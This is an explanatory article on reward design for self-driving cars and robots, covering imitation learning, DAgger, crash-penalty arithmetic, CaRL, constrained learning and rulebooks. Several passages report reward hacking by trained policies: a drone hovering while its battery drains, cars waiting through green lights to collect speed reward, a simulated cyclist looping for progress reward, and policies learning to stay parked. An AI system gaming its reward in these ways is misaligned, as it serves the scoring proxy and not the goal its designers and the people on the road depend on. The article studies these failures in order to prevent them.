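# Reward design, fleet feedback and the simulation gap in self-driving cars and robots

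## How cars and robots are trained, and where the reward comes in

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the machine so that its later actions earn higher rewards. In chess or Go the rules of the game supply the score, but for a car on a public road or a robot in a kitchen, someone has to decide how to set it. They have to choose, for example, how to score a drive in which the car arrived two minutes late, braked too hard once and gave a cyclist plenty of room. Training then pushes the machine to earn higher scores, even if the scoring rule is flawed.

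Developers of self-driving cars and robots usually train a neural network to copy human drivers or operators first, then use a reward to correct the remaining errors. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these two stages for models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Companies publish little about the rewards they use in the second stage.

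### The basic terms

A car drives itself down a narrow lane with a safety driver behind the wheel. Once a second, its software receives a camera image and outputs a steering angle and a speed. This software is the *policy*, which maps what the machine senses to what it does. One run down the lane is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. For a robot, a trajectory might be one attempt at folding a shirt. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, in this example the metres covered in that second. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, so if the safety driver takes control after 120 metres, the return is 120.

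Suppose the car has drifted close to the verge. From this position, the policy steers back half of the time and carries straight on the other half. Steering back slows the car, so it covers 4 metres in the next second instead of 5. The immediate reward is therefore 1 metre higher for carrying straight on, but the car then travels only another 15 metres on average, compared with 76 after steering back. The total is 80 metres for steering back and 20 for carrying straight on. Their average, 50, is the *value* of being near the verge, which is the expected return from that situation under this policy. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus this value, so it is +30 for steering back and −30 for carrying straight on.

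On a real road nobody knows these averages, so developers train a *value function*, often a second neural network, to estimate them. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the simplest estimate of the advantage:

advantage = reward now + γ × value of the next state − value of the present state

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. When γ is 1, the total in the example is 4 + 76 − 50 = 30. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

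### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning needs no reward. The policy is trained on records of what a human driver could see and what the driver did, and is adjusted until its output differs as little as possible, on average, from the human's. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method can get a policy started on relatively little data, but that good demonstrations are costly, often noisy, and include too few of the rare events that matter most. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) reports that pure imitation was insufficient even with 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving.

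The main problem is that a policy's own actions change the inputs it receives next. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images from its edge. A policy that drifts slightly off centre receives images that were less common in its training data, steers a little worse, and drifts further.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how bad this can get. Let ε be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert in situations the expert met, and T the number of decisions in a run. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the machine in an unfamiliar situation, and every remaining decision is wrong too. That first mistake can happen at any of the T decisions and lead to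 up to T more, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in ten thousand, Tε is 0.06 and T²ε is 36.

Later theory includes both more optimistic and more pessimistic results. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that a different training loss, which penalises the policy more the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action, yields a guarantee for deterministic experts that does not worsen with the length of the run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in seemingly benign systems. The two results are compatible because, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior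 Cloning* (2025), the more optimistic guarantees depend on matching the expert in a statistical sense that is not feasible for continuous control. The pessimistic result is the relevant one for cars and robot arms, although predicting several actions at a time helps, as does demonstration data that strays further from the ideal path.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first drives, and the policy trains on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached. The policy trains again on the old and new data combined, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can keep control part of the time, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never meet.

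They tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by a human expert did not reduce the copying policy's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and it learned little from them about recovering. With DAgger, which collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the copying policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the data held no example of getting free.

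DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where u is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road u is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) points out that DAgger also treats every disagreement with the expert as equally serious. Beside the cliff, it would count steering slightly towards the drop as the same size of error as steering slightly towards the rock face. Training needs some measure of consequences to tell these errors apart.

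### What a reward adds

A reward supplies that measure. It can also distinguish between behaviours that imitation scores equally. Yang and colleagues give the example of two planned paths equally far from the human's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking and acceleration. A reward also makes it possible for a policy to outperform its demonstrations, which a policy that only copies can at best match.

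The most common family of methods lets the policy try various actions, uses the value function to estimate each action's advantage, and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. These methods cannot reinforce a manoeuvre that the policy never tries. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used version, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set limit, typically 10 or 20 per cent, in one round of updates, because large changes make training unstable.

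In *online* learning, the policy acts and learns from the results, so training on a real vehicle means the policy makes real mistakes. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses stored trajectories and their rewards, with no new trial and error. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Training begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The method keeps both poor and good actions in the data, and gives the model an extra input that marks whether an action's advantage was high. Offline learning is limited because stored data contain no results for actions that nobody took.

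In simulation, a policy can learn online without causing real crashes. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulator used for online learning must be *closed-loop*, meaning that the policy's actions affect what happens next. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, compares replaying a recording to stepping into a video in which the traffic does not react to the car. An *open-loop* test, which compares the policy with a fixed recording, cannot show whether the policy would have recovered from its own error. Even a closed-loop simulator differs from the road, and this difference is known as the simulation gap.

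Training maximises the reward as written, which can lead to *reward hacking*, where a system scores highly through behaviour its designers did not want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that collects its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the proxy used in training. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, when all policies are allowed, including those that act with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant and so expresses no preference. Practically every useful reward is therefore hackable in principle. But we can infer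 little about a particular car from this because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces will be good, poor or catastrophic.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to engineering practice: a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true one as long as the machine behaves like some base policy. Optimisation can break that correlation. For example, metres driven may be a fair sign of good driving while a car still drives much as people do, but a bad one after long training on metres alone. The paper proposes penalising departures from the base policy, which is one good reason to copy humans before adding the reward.

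### An early complete case: Learning to Drive in a Day

In 2018 the British company Wayve skipped the copying stage. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a policy with random initial settings into a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kg, and had it learn to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The policy received the image from one forward camera, the speed and the steering angle, and it output a steering angle and a target speed. It had no map or information about where the lane lay.

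The reward at each step was forward speed, and the run ended when the safety driver took control. Speed added up over time is distance, so the return was in effect the distance driven before the takeover, though the team's discount factor of 0.9 gave more weight to metres driven sooner. A run also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, a sensible precaution because the reward encouraged the car to drive faster.

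To make the car try different actions, the software added random noise to the policy's output, and the team had to balance the amount of noise against the safety driver's comfort. After each takeover, the driver spent about 10 seconds returning the car to the middle of the lane, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. The driver could also cancel a run. Some takeovers happened because another vehicle needed to use the road, and these were not evidence of bad steering.

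| Policy | Training runs | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no takeover | 0 |

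The best version, which first compressed each image into a small set of numbers, learned to drive the whole road after covering less than the road's length in training. The figures are each model's best result, on one road at low speed. The quarter of an hour of training also excludes the work done in a purpose-built simulator, where the team chose the algorithm and its settings before trying them on the car. In that simulator, compressing the images had helped little.

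Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that their reward took no account of a destination. A car could raise its score by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which would be a mild form of reward hacking. The reward also gives the policy less to learn from as it improves, because a car that needs help every 20 metres produces many takeovers, while one that needs help every thousand kilometres produces almost none. Each real trial still requires a person, a road and a reset.

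Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?* quotes Wayve asking readers to imagine a larger version, in which a fleet starts at "95% the quality of a human driver" and improves by learning from its safety drivers' takeovers. By the end of 2019, the company was describing a more conventional system that learned by copying human driving (Wayve, 2019). In February 2026, *Wayve raises $1.2B with plans to bring robotaxis to London* (Demaitre, 2026) reported that the company planned commercial robotaxi trials that year.

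### The pipeline today

Developers now combine these methods in sequence, starting with imitation on large collections of human driving or robot operation, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. The system in *AXE* (2026) first learns from real driving logs to choose among 8,192 candidate trajectories. It then trains with PPO in a simulator built from reconstructed 3D scenes, where a collision or leaving the road ends the run at once. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar inner loop, in which the driving policy receives "rewards or penalties" in simulation, but gives no formula for them. After deployment, developers can also train on fleet feedback, which is any usable training signal from machines in operation. At Waymo, an automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, the company generates better alternatives as training data,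 and the revised policy goes through simulation and a safety review before it reaches the road. Amin and colleagues do the equivalent with robots. They label each attempt as a success or failure, let a person correct mistakes as they happen, and retrain both the value function and the policy. Training on fleet feedback is *post-training*, meaning further training of a model that already works, although Yang and colleagues use the term for everything after imitation. In the driving research they surveyed, most studies still treat takeovers and other failures as a fixed dataset for a single round of training, and few repeat the cycle of deployment and retraining.

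## Hand-written rewards for driving and how to check them

Published rewards for driving are usually sums. The designer lists what a good drive should contain, gives each item a weight and adds up the results at every step. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, train a policy in the simulator MetaDrive with a typical example:

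reward = progress + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h) − (distance from lane centre ÷ lane width) + final term

Progress is the distance gained along the centre line since the last step. The progress and speed terms count only if the car is driving in the right direction. The final term is zero until the run ends, when it becomes a bonus for completing the route or −40 for crashing or leaving the road.

If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a car at 72 km/h travels 2 metres per step. With progress measured in metres, it gets 2 points for progress and 0.09 for speed. Driving 35 cm off centre in a lane 3.5 metres wide subtracts 0.1, so the total reward for the step is 1.99. The crash penalty of 40 cancels the reward from about 20 such steps, or two seconds of driving. A crash also ends the run, so the car loses any reward it would have received on the rest of the route. The formula alone can't be used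 to judge whether 40 is a sensible penalty.

### Eight checks

A designer can find many faults in such a reward by examining its formula before training a policy on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks, most of which need only the reward and some arithmetic, and applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Of the ten publications studied closely, nine omitted details that the researchers then obtained from their authors. The results cover academic work up to 2021, mostly in simulators, and are no guide to the rewards that companies used.

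| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Terms reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Tolerance for risk | Driving outscores parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The trained policy repeats unwanted behaviour that earns reward | One mild case, in a racing game |
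| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms cover the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the policy drove well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, step length or conditions for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers |

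Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward. The other four give warnings.

Shaping, which rewards behaviour that usually goes with good driving, was the most common fault a reader could spot directly. The 13 papers that used it rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues contrast such terms with real outcomes, such as fuel cost. Saving fuel can also conflict with safety, because accelerating out of danger burns fuel. If the weights are correct, though, a policy that earns more reward by trading fuel against collisions drives better overall, whereas one that earns more for lane position may drive worse. One team training cars for a racing game acknowledged that its cars missed the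 best line through bends because the reward held them to the centre of the track. Four papers clearly used no shaping, including Wayve's *Learning to Drive in a Day*, which rewarded distance.

A designer can check a reward's order of preference by calculating the returns for two drives that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gave 1 point per metre of progress and a small bonus for gaining speed. It deducted 2 points for fully leaving the lane and 0.00002 for completely wrecking the car. On a 1 km route, the drive that crashed halfway scored 501, staying parked scored 0 and a finished trip scored 1,003. Under six other rewards, the crash also scored higher than staying parked, although one of the seven rewards was for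 the racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

This failure matters when a safe finish is uncertain, because the reward then gives the car too little incentive to slow down, wait or refuse the trip. It does not mean that training would produce a car that crashes on purpose, since a policy that can avoid the crash still scores highest by finishing the trip.

Designers can extend this check from one pair of drives to many. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking of drives agrees with a person's. The measure is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. For the three drives above, the 2017 CARLA reward matches the person's ranking on two pairs and reverses it on the third, so it scores one third. The paper warns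 that the measure is only as reliable as the preferences people give. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the measure to score rewards built with the help of language models, with highway driving as one of three tests.

Outcomes missing from a reward are harder to find by calculation. For example, a reward for progress without a term for comfort does not penalize violent braking. Double counting can be just as hard to spot. A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both cover damage to the car, even though the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair charge also covers ordinary wear. Even progress is difficult to define. If the reward is based on the proportion of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the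 rest before they start, although Knox and colleagues prefer the one that cancels.

### How many kilometres a crash is worth

A reward can pass the parking test and still give very dangerous driving a higher expected return than parking. For example, a reward might give 100 points for finishing a 10 km trip, 50 for completing half of it, and nothing for staying parked. With a crash penalty of 51, a crash halfway scores −1, just below parking. Knox and colleagues measure how much risk such a reward allows by calculating its *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return.

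Let p be the proportion of trips that finish, and let the rest end in a crash halfway. At the indifference point,

return when parked = p × return for a finished trip + (1 − p) × return for a crash

Solving for p gives

p = (parked − crash) ÷ (finished − crash)

For each crash there are p ÷ (1 − p) finished trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. The distance driven per crash is therefore

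km per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

In the example, let C be the crash penalty, so that a crash halfway scores 50 − C. Then p is (C − 50) ÷ (C + 50), and the number of completed trips per crash, p ÷ (1 − p), is (C − 50) ÷ 100. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives C ÷ 100 trips per crash, or C ÷ 10 km at 10 km per trip. A penalty of 200 therefore makes driving as good as parking at one crash every 20 km. As a check, the car earns 10 points per kilometre, so 20 km of driving earns the 200 points that one crash deducts. To move the indifference point to one crash per 500,000 km, the designer needs a penalty of 5,000,000.

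Fewer crashes always score better under this reward, so training may produce a policy much safer than the indifference point of one crash per 20 km. But the same exchange rate applies whenever the car has to trade safety against progress. With a penalty of 200, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash lowers the expected reward by 0.2 points, the amount earned by 20 metres of progress, not counting the reward lost on the rest of the trip.

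Only two of the nine rewards ranked standing still above crashing, and both still favoured driving even at an extreme risk of crashing. One, for turning at a junction, gave 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds elapsed. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for standing still and 0.8 for success, so driving and standing still score the same on average when the probability of success, p, is 0.835. Because the manoeuvre covers only about 20 metres, this break-even point is equivalent to one crash per 0.11 km. The other reward, for driving through crowds, was stricter, with a break-even point of one crash per 1.02 km.

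For comparison, the researchers estimated a drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37. At its indifference point, even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as this imaginary driver has. The comparison is rough because it relies on assumed speeds and route lengths, and because a kilometre of junctions and crowds contains more hazards than an average kilometre of American road. But these problems would have to be enormous to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

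The checks have not changed common practice. If progress is measured in metres, the 2026 reward from Li and colleagues has an indifference point of about one crash per 40 metres, and a bonus for finishing would make the reward even more lenient towards crashes.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to set the weights by intuition. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone concerned, one death then counts as much as 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. A passenger's fear or a cyclist's discomfort would be harder to price.

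### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers add shaping because a reward for outcomes alone can be almost impossible to learn from. If the only reward is a point for reaching a destination 5 km away, a policy that starts with random actions will practically never collect it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add hints to a reward without changing which policies are best, provided the hints take a particular form:

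extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the *potential*, is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the number of metres of the route covered so far. With that choice and γ at 1, the car gains a point for every metre forward and loses one for every metre back. When the run ends, for whatever reason, the potential returns to zero and the car loses all the points it gained this way. The extra rewards therefore add up to the same total for every drive from a given starting point, so they cannot change the ranking of the drives. But they give the policy feedback at each step on whether the car is getting closer to its destination.

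A bonus without this form can change the ranking of policies. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward forever. A bonus based on a potential would have subtracted as much on the way back as it added on the way out. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures in shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. They also proved that any other added reward can make an inferior policy the best one, so the form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the ranking.

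The progress term in the 2017 CARLA reward resembles a potential, since it adds points for metres gained and subtracts them for metres lost. But the car kept its points after a crash, which is why crashing at 500 metres scored so far above parking. To apply the theorem, a designer has to decide which terms are the true reward and which are only hints. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the 13 papers that used shaping, and none separated the two.

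### Tuning by trial and error

The eight teams that described their process all worked in much the same way. They chose reward terms, trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the terms or their weights until they were satisfied. Weights chosen this way suit the algorithm, training time and roads used in the trial runs, and may not suit others.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed through computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward, so that it works well with one learning algorithm and its settings but worse with others. They also found overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts tended to judge each action in each situation separately, whereas training maximises the total reward. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for every second in the correct lane and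 10 for arriving. Both rewards seem reasonable, but a car that stays in the correct lane and arrives after a minute earns 70 points, while one that stays in the lane for 200 seconds without arriving earns 200.

Longer training can expose faults that did not appear in trial runs. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which a system's behaviour changes abruptly and its true reward drops sharply. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, which would make such surprises more likely. They do not object to adjusting hints that are separate from the true reward, or to changing the true reward when watching a policy has taught the designer something about what the task requires.

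Test scores may also fail to show the effect of a reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies that had different rewards but the same network design and the same training data from Waymo's cars. The basic reward deducted 1 point each for a collision, leaving the road and running a red light. The minimal reward added 0.2 for each step with progress and deducted 0.2 for leaving the route. The complete reward also rewarded comfort, penalised speeding, and deducted up to 0.2 when a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away at current speeds. All three policies were about 97 per cent accurate.

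These networks divide a fixed total of attention among 280 inputs, which describe the car, other road users, the road, traffic lights and the planned route. The route received 7.1 per cent of the attention with the basic reward, 33.5 per cent with the minimal reward and 16.4 per cent with the complete one. Other road users received 4.2 per cent with the minimal reward and 5.6 per cent with the complete one. The figure for the basic reward comes from only three traffic scenes, compared with 50 for each of the others, and attention weights do not prove that an input influenced a decision. Although the policy with the complete reward gave more attention to other road users than the one with the minimal reward, eight of its 50 runs ended early in a collision or off the road, while none of the minimal-reward runs did.

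### CaRL: one reward for completing the route

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards that sum many terms also prevent developers from training on more data. The paper compares its reward with that of Roach, a 2021 planner for the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward adds up how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and heading, all set by hand-written rules.

At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward for speed at every step, with no risk of a collision. Traffic lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies therefore learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward during the next red. Many stopped doing this later in training, but even a finished policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, and sped up again once past it.

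The CaRL reward consists mainly of a single quantity:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × soft factors − T

Each soft factor lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when the car obeys the corresponding rule. The speeding factor, for example, falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it. Another factor halves the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds, if a constant-speed forecast predicts a collision within one second. On a 1 km route, each metre is normally worth 0.1 points. Driving 4 km/h over the limit reduces this to 0.05, and a predicted collision as well reduces it to 0.025. Serious violations, including collisions, running a red light and leaving the road, end the run. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

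Jaeger and colleagues based their reward on three principles. First, the total reward is finite, at 100 points for a whole route, so waiting at lights earns nothing. Second, the reward is for what the car achieves, and the policy learns how to achieve it. Third, the driving that earns the highest return also earns the highest benchmark score. They only partly followed the second principle, because one soft factor reduces the reward as the car moves away from the lane centre. Knox and colleagues count such terms as shaping. Without the lane-centre factor, the policy learned to drive but ignored lanes.

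Simple rewards like this were thought to work poorly for driving among other traffic because they give little guidance at each step. This one did work poorly at the usual training settings, but that changed when the team raised the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the policy. The scores below are CARLA driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for violations and have a maximum of 100. Each score is an average over five training runs.

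| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many added terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the Roach reward produced policies that did not drive at all on many routes. A stationary car that is correctly placed and pointing the right way already collects two of the rewards, and any clumsy attempt to drive risks losing them. The researchers hypothesize that small batches make the training updates noisy enough to move a policy out of this behavior, while large batches average out the noise. Whatever the cause, the failure matters because developers need large batches to train efficiently on many simulators at once.

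CaRL scored 64 with 300 million steps, a mini-batch of 16,384 and other improvements. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and a planner trained by imitation scored 62. The best planner scored 73, using hand-written rules and advance information about the test scenarios. CaRL also had advantages, since it received the exact positions of everything around it instead of camera images and was tested in towns it had trained in. The team did not test it on a real car.

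One of their own results also limits the case for simple rewards. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, they replaced some of the soft factors with added terms, weighted as in nuPlan's scoring rule, and doubled the training data. The score rose from 91.3 to 93.9. In preliminary tests with CARLA, the same approach made driving worse because cars there start from rest and can learn to stay still, whereas cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the recorded human driver.

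### Learnable rewards and acceptable risk

Knox's parking test can be applied to CaRL using its published constants. A car that drives perfectly for half the route and then crashes scores 50 − 1 = 49 points. A car that never moves scores 0, because the run ends without a penalty after 90 seconds. CaRL's reward therefore ranks the crash above parking, as the seven earlier rewards do. A full route earns 100 points and each crash loses 1, so driving and parking would score the same if the car crashed once per 1 per cent of the route, or every 10 metres on the 1 km routes used in training.

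CaRL's policy crashes far less often than that, because a crash also loses future reward, by an amount that depends on the discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, with a long stretch of a 1 km route still ahead, the discounted future reward is about 4.6 points, so a crash loses about 5.6 points in all. Waiting two seconds reduces the return by about 0.8 points. If no soft factor applies, not waiting therefore gives a higher expected return whenever it carries a crash risk below about 15 per cent. The penalty for predicted collisions discourages many such risks, but it cannot account for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

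The nuPlan version does better on the parking test. Its scenes always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early would have no further reason to avoid collisions. The team therefore added a bonus for every step that the car survives, worth 60 of the 100 points over a full scene. Standing still now scores 60, which is correctly higher than the 49.6 for a crash halfway through the scene and the route. However, driving still scores the same as standing still when the car crashes about once per 11 seconds of driving.

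Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that an untrained policy would not lose reward by starting to drive. Under the earlier reward of 10 points per kilometre, an early policy that crashes once per kilometre scores better by driving than by parking only if the crash penalty is below 10 points. A rate of one crash per 500,000 km requires a penalty of 5,000,000 points. With that penalty, the early policy would lose almost 5,000,000 points for each kilometre it drove, so it would learn to stay parked.

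Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty used in training can rise as the policy improves. Once the car crashes only once per 100 km, the penalty can be nearly 1,000 and driving will still score higher than parking. The designer can keep raising the penalty as crashes become rarer, until it reaches the full amount. The true reward stays the same throughout. The reduced penalty is temporary shaping and does not affect which policy is best once it ends. They also recommend starting from a policy that already drives well, which imitation learning can provide.

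A policy learns nothing from a crash penalty unless crashes occur in training. CaRL's 300 million training steps amount to about 8,300 hours of driving, or some 137,000 km at its average speed. A policy that crashes once per 500,000 km would probably not crash at all in that distance. Simulators can make hazards more frequent, and the script that generates CaRL's training routes tries to place a hazardous scenario about every 100 metres. But this makes a simulated kilometre much more dangerous than a real one, and the designer has to know how much more before converting a target crash rate for real roads into a penalty.

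Knox and colleagues called for evidence that a policy can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks. CaRL shows that a policy can learn to drive in traffic with far fewer hints than researchers had thought necessary, but it still relies on a very small penalty for a crash. Some designers rank the objectives instead of setting a penalty, so that no amount of progress can make up for a collision.

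## Putting safety, law and comfort in order

When a reward adds up weighted terms, a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a penalty on another. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The reward deducts 20 points for passing with less than 1.5 metres of room, half a point for each second of delay and 2 points each time the car brakes. If waiting means braking twice, a close pass scores better once the wait exceeds 32 seconds. Raising the close-pass penalty to 200 raises that threshold to 392 seconds, but a long enough delay still outweighs the cyclist's safety. A designer could set the penalty too high for any realistic delay to outweigh, but very large penalties can teach an untrained policy to stay parked. The penalties also have to be in proportion to one another, because a car that is penalised more for crossing a solid line than for a collision will not cross the line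 to avoid one.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states how many violations are acceptable, for example one close pass per 1,000 km. Training then looks for the highest return among the policies that stay within the limit. The usual method combines the return and the limit in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

Lagrangian = expected return − λ × (expected violations − limit)

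The multiplier λ acts as the penalty for one violation, and the algorithm sets it. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the violations and adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured violations − limit), but never below zero

Suppose the limit is one close pass per 1,000 km, the penalty λ starts at 20 and the step size is 5. If the policy makes five close passes per 1,000 km, four more than the limit, λ rises by 5 × 4 to 40. The policy then trains with the higher penalty and makes fewer close passes. If their number falls below the limit, λ falls too, so the car does not wait behind cyclists more than the limit requires. The designer chooses a violation rate, which other people can debate and check, and does not have to work out which penalty would produce it.

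The finished policy still trades safety against time. If λ settles at 60, a close pass again scores better than waiting once the wait reaches 112 seconds. The limit applies to the average over many drives, so a policy can meet it despite frequent close passes on one road if it makes none on others. During training, the policy may exceed the limit many times. If no policy can meet the limit, perhaps because other drivers cause some of the violations, λ keeps rising until progress has almost no weight and the car learns to stay still.

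Rare events are also hard to limit this way. If the limit is one crash per 500,000 km, most rounds of training would contain no crash, so λ would drift down until crashes became common enough to count. A designer can limit near misses instead, but then has to know how near misses relate to crashes.

### Ranking the rules

Ranking the rules removes the need to decide how much of one violation is worth how much of another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the number of seconds spent above it. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car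 that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. The method forbids no outcome, because sometimes every option is bad and the car has to take the least bad one.

A *rulebook* ranks these rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If avoiding collisions ranks first, staying behind a double line second, and saving time third, the car crosses the line to avoid hitting an obstacle but never to save time.

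The order can be partial, leaving some rules unranked against each other. Censi and colleagues give the example of four paths for a car with an obstacle in its lane.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
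| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The rulebook ranks not being blocked first and path length last. The lane-keeping and clearance rules come between them and are not ranked against each other. This makes path a the worst, and c better than d because it is shorter. Paths b and c cannot be ranked against each other, so the planning software may choose either. A developer who wants a definite answer can rank lane keeping above clearance, which makes b the best path, or the reverse, which favours c.

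Censi and colleagues proved that three kinds of refinement never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A company could therefore start with one rulebook for all countries and refine it for each. The guarantee does not cover adding a local traffic law that has to rank above comfort, since that rule would not go at the bottom.

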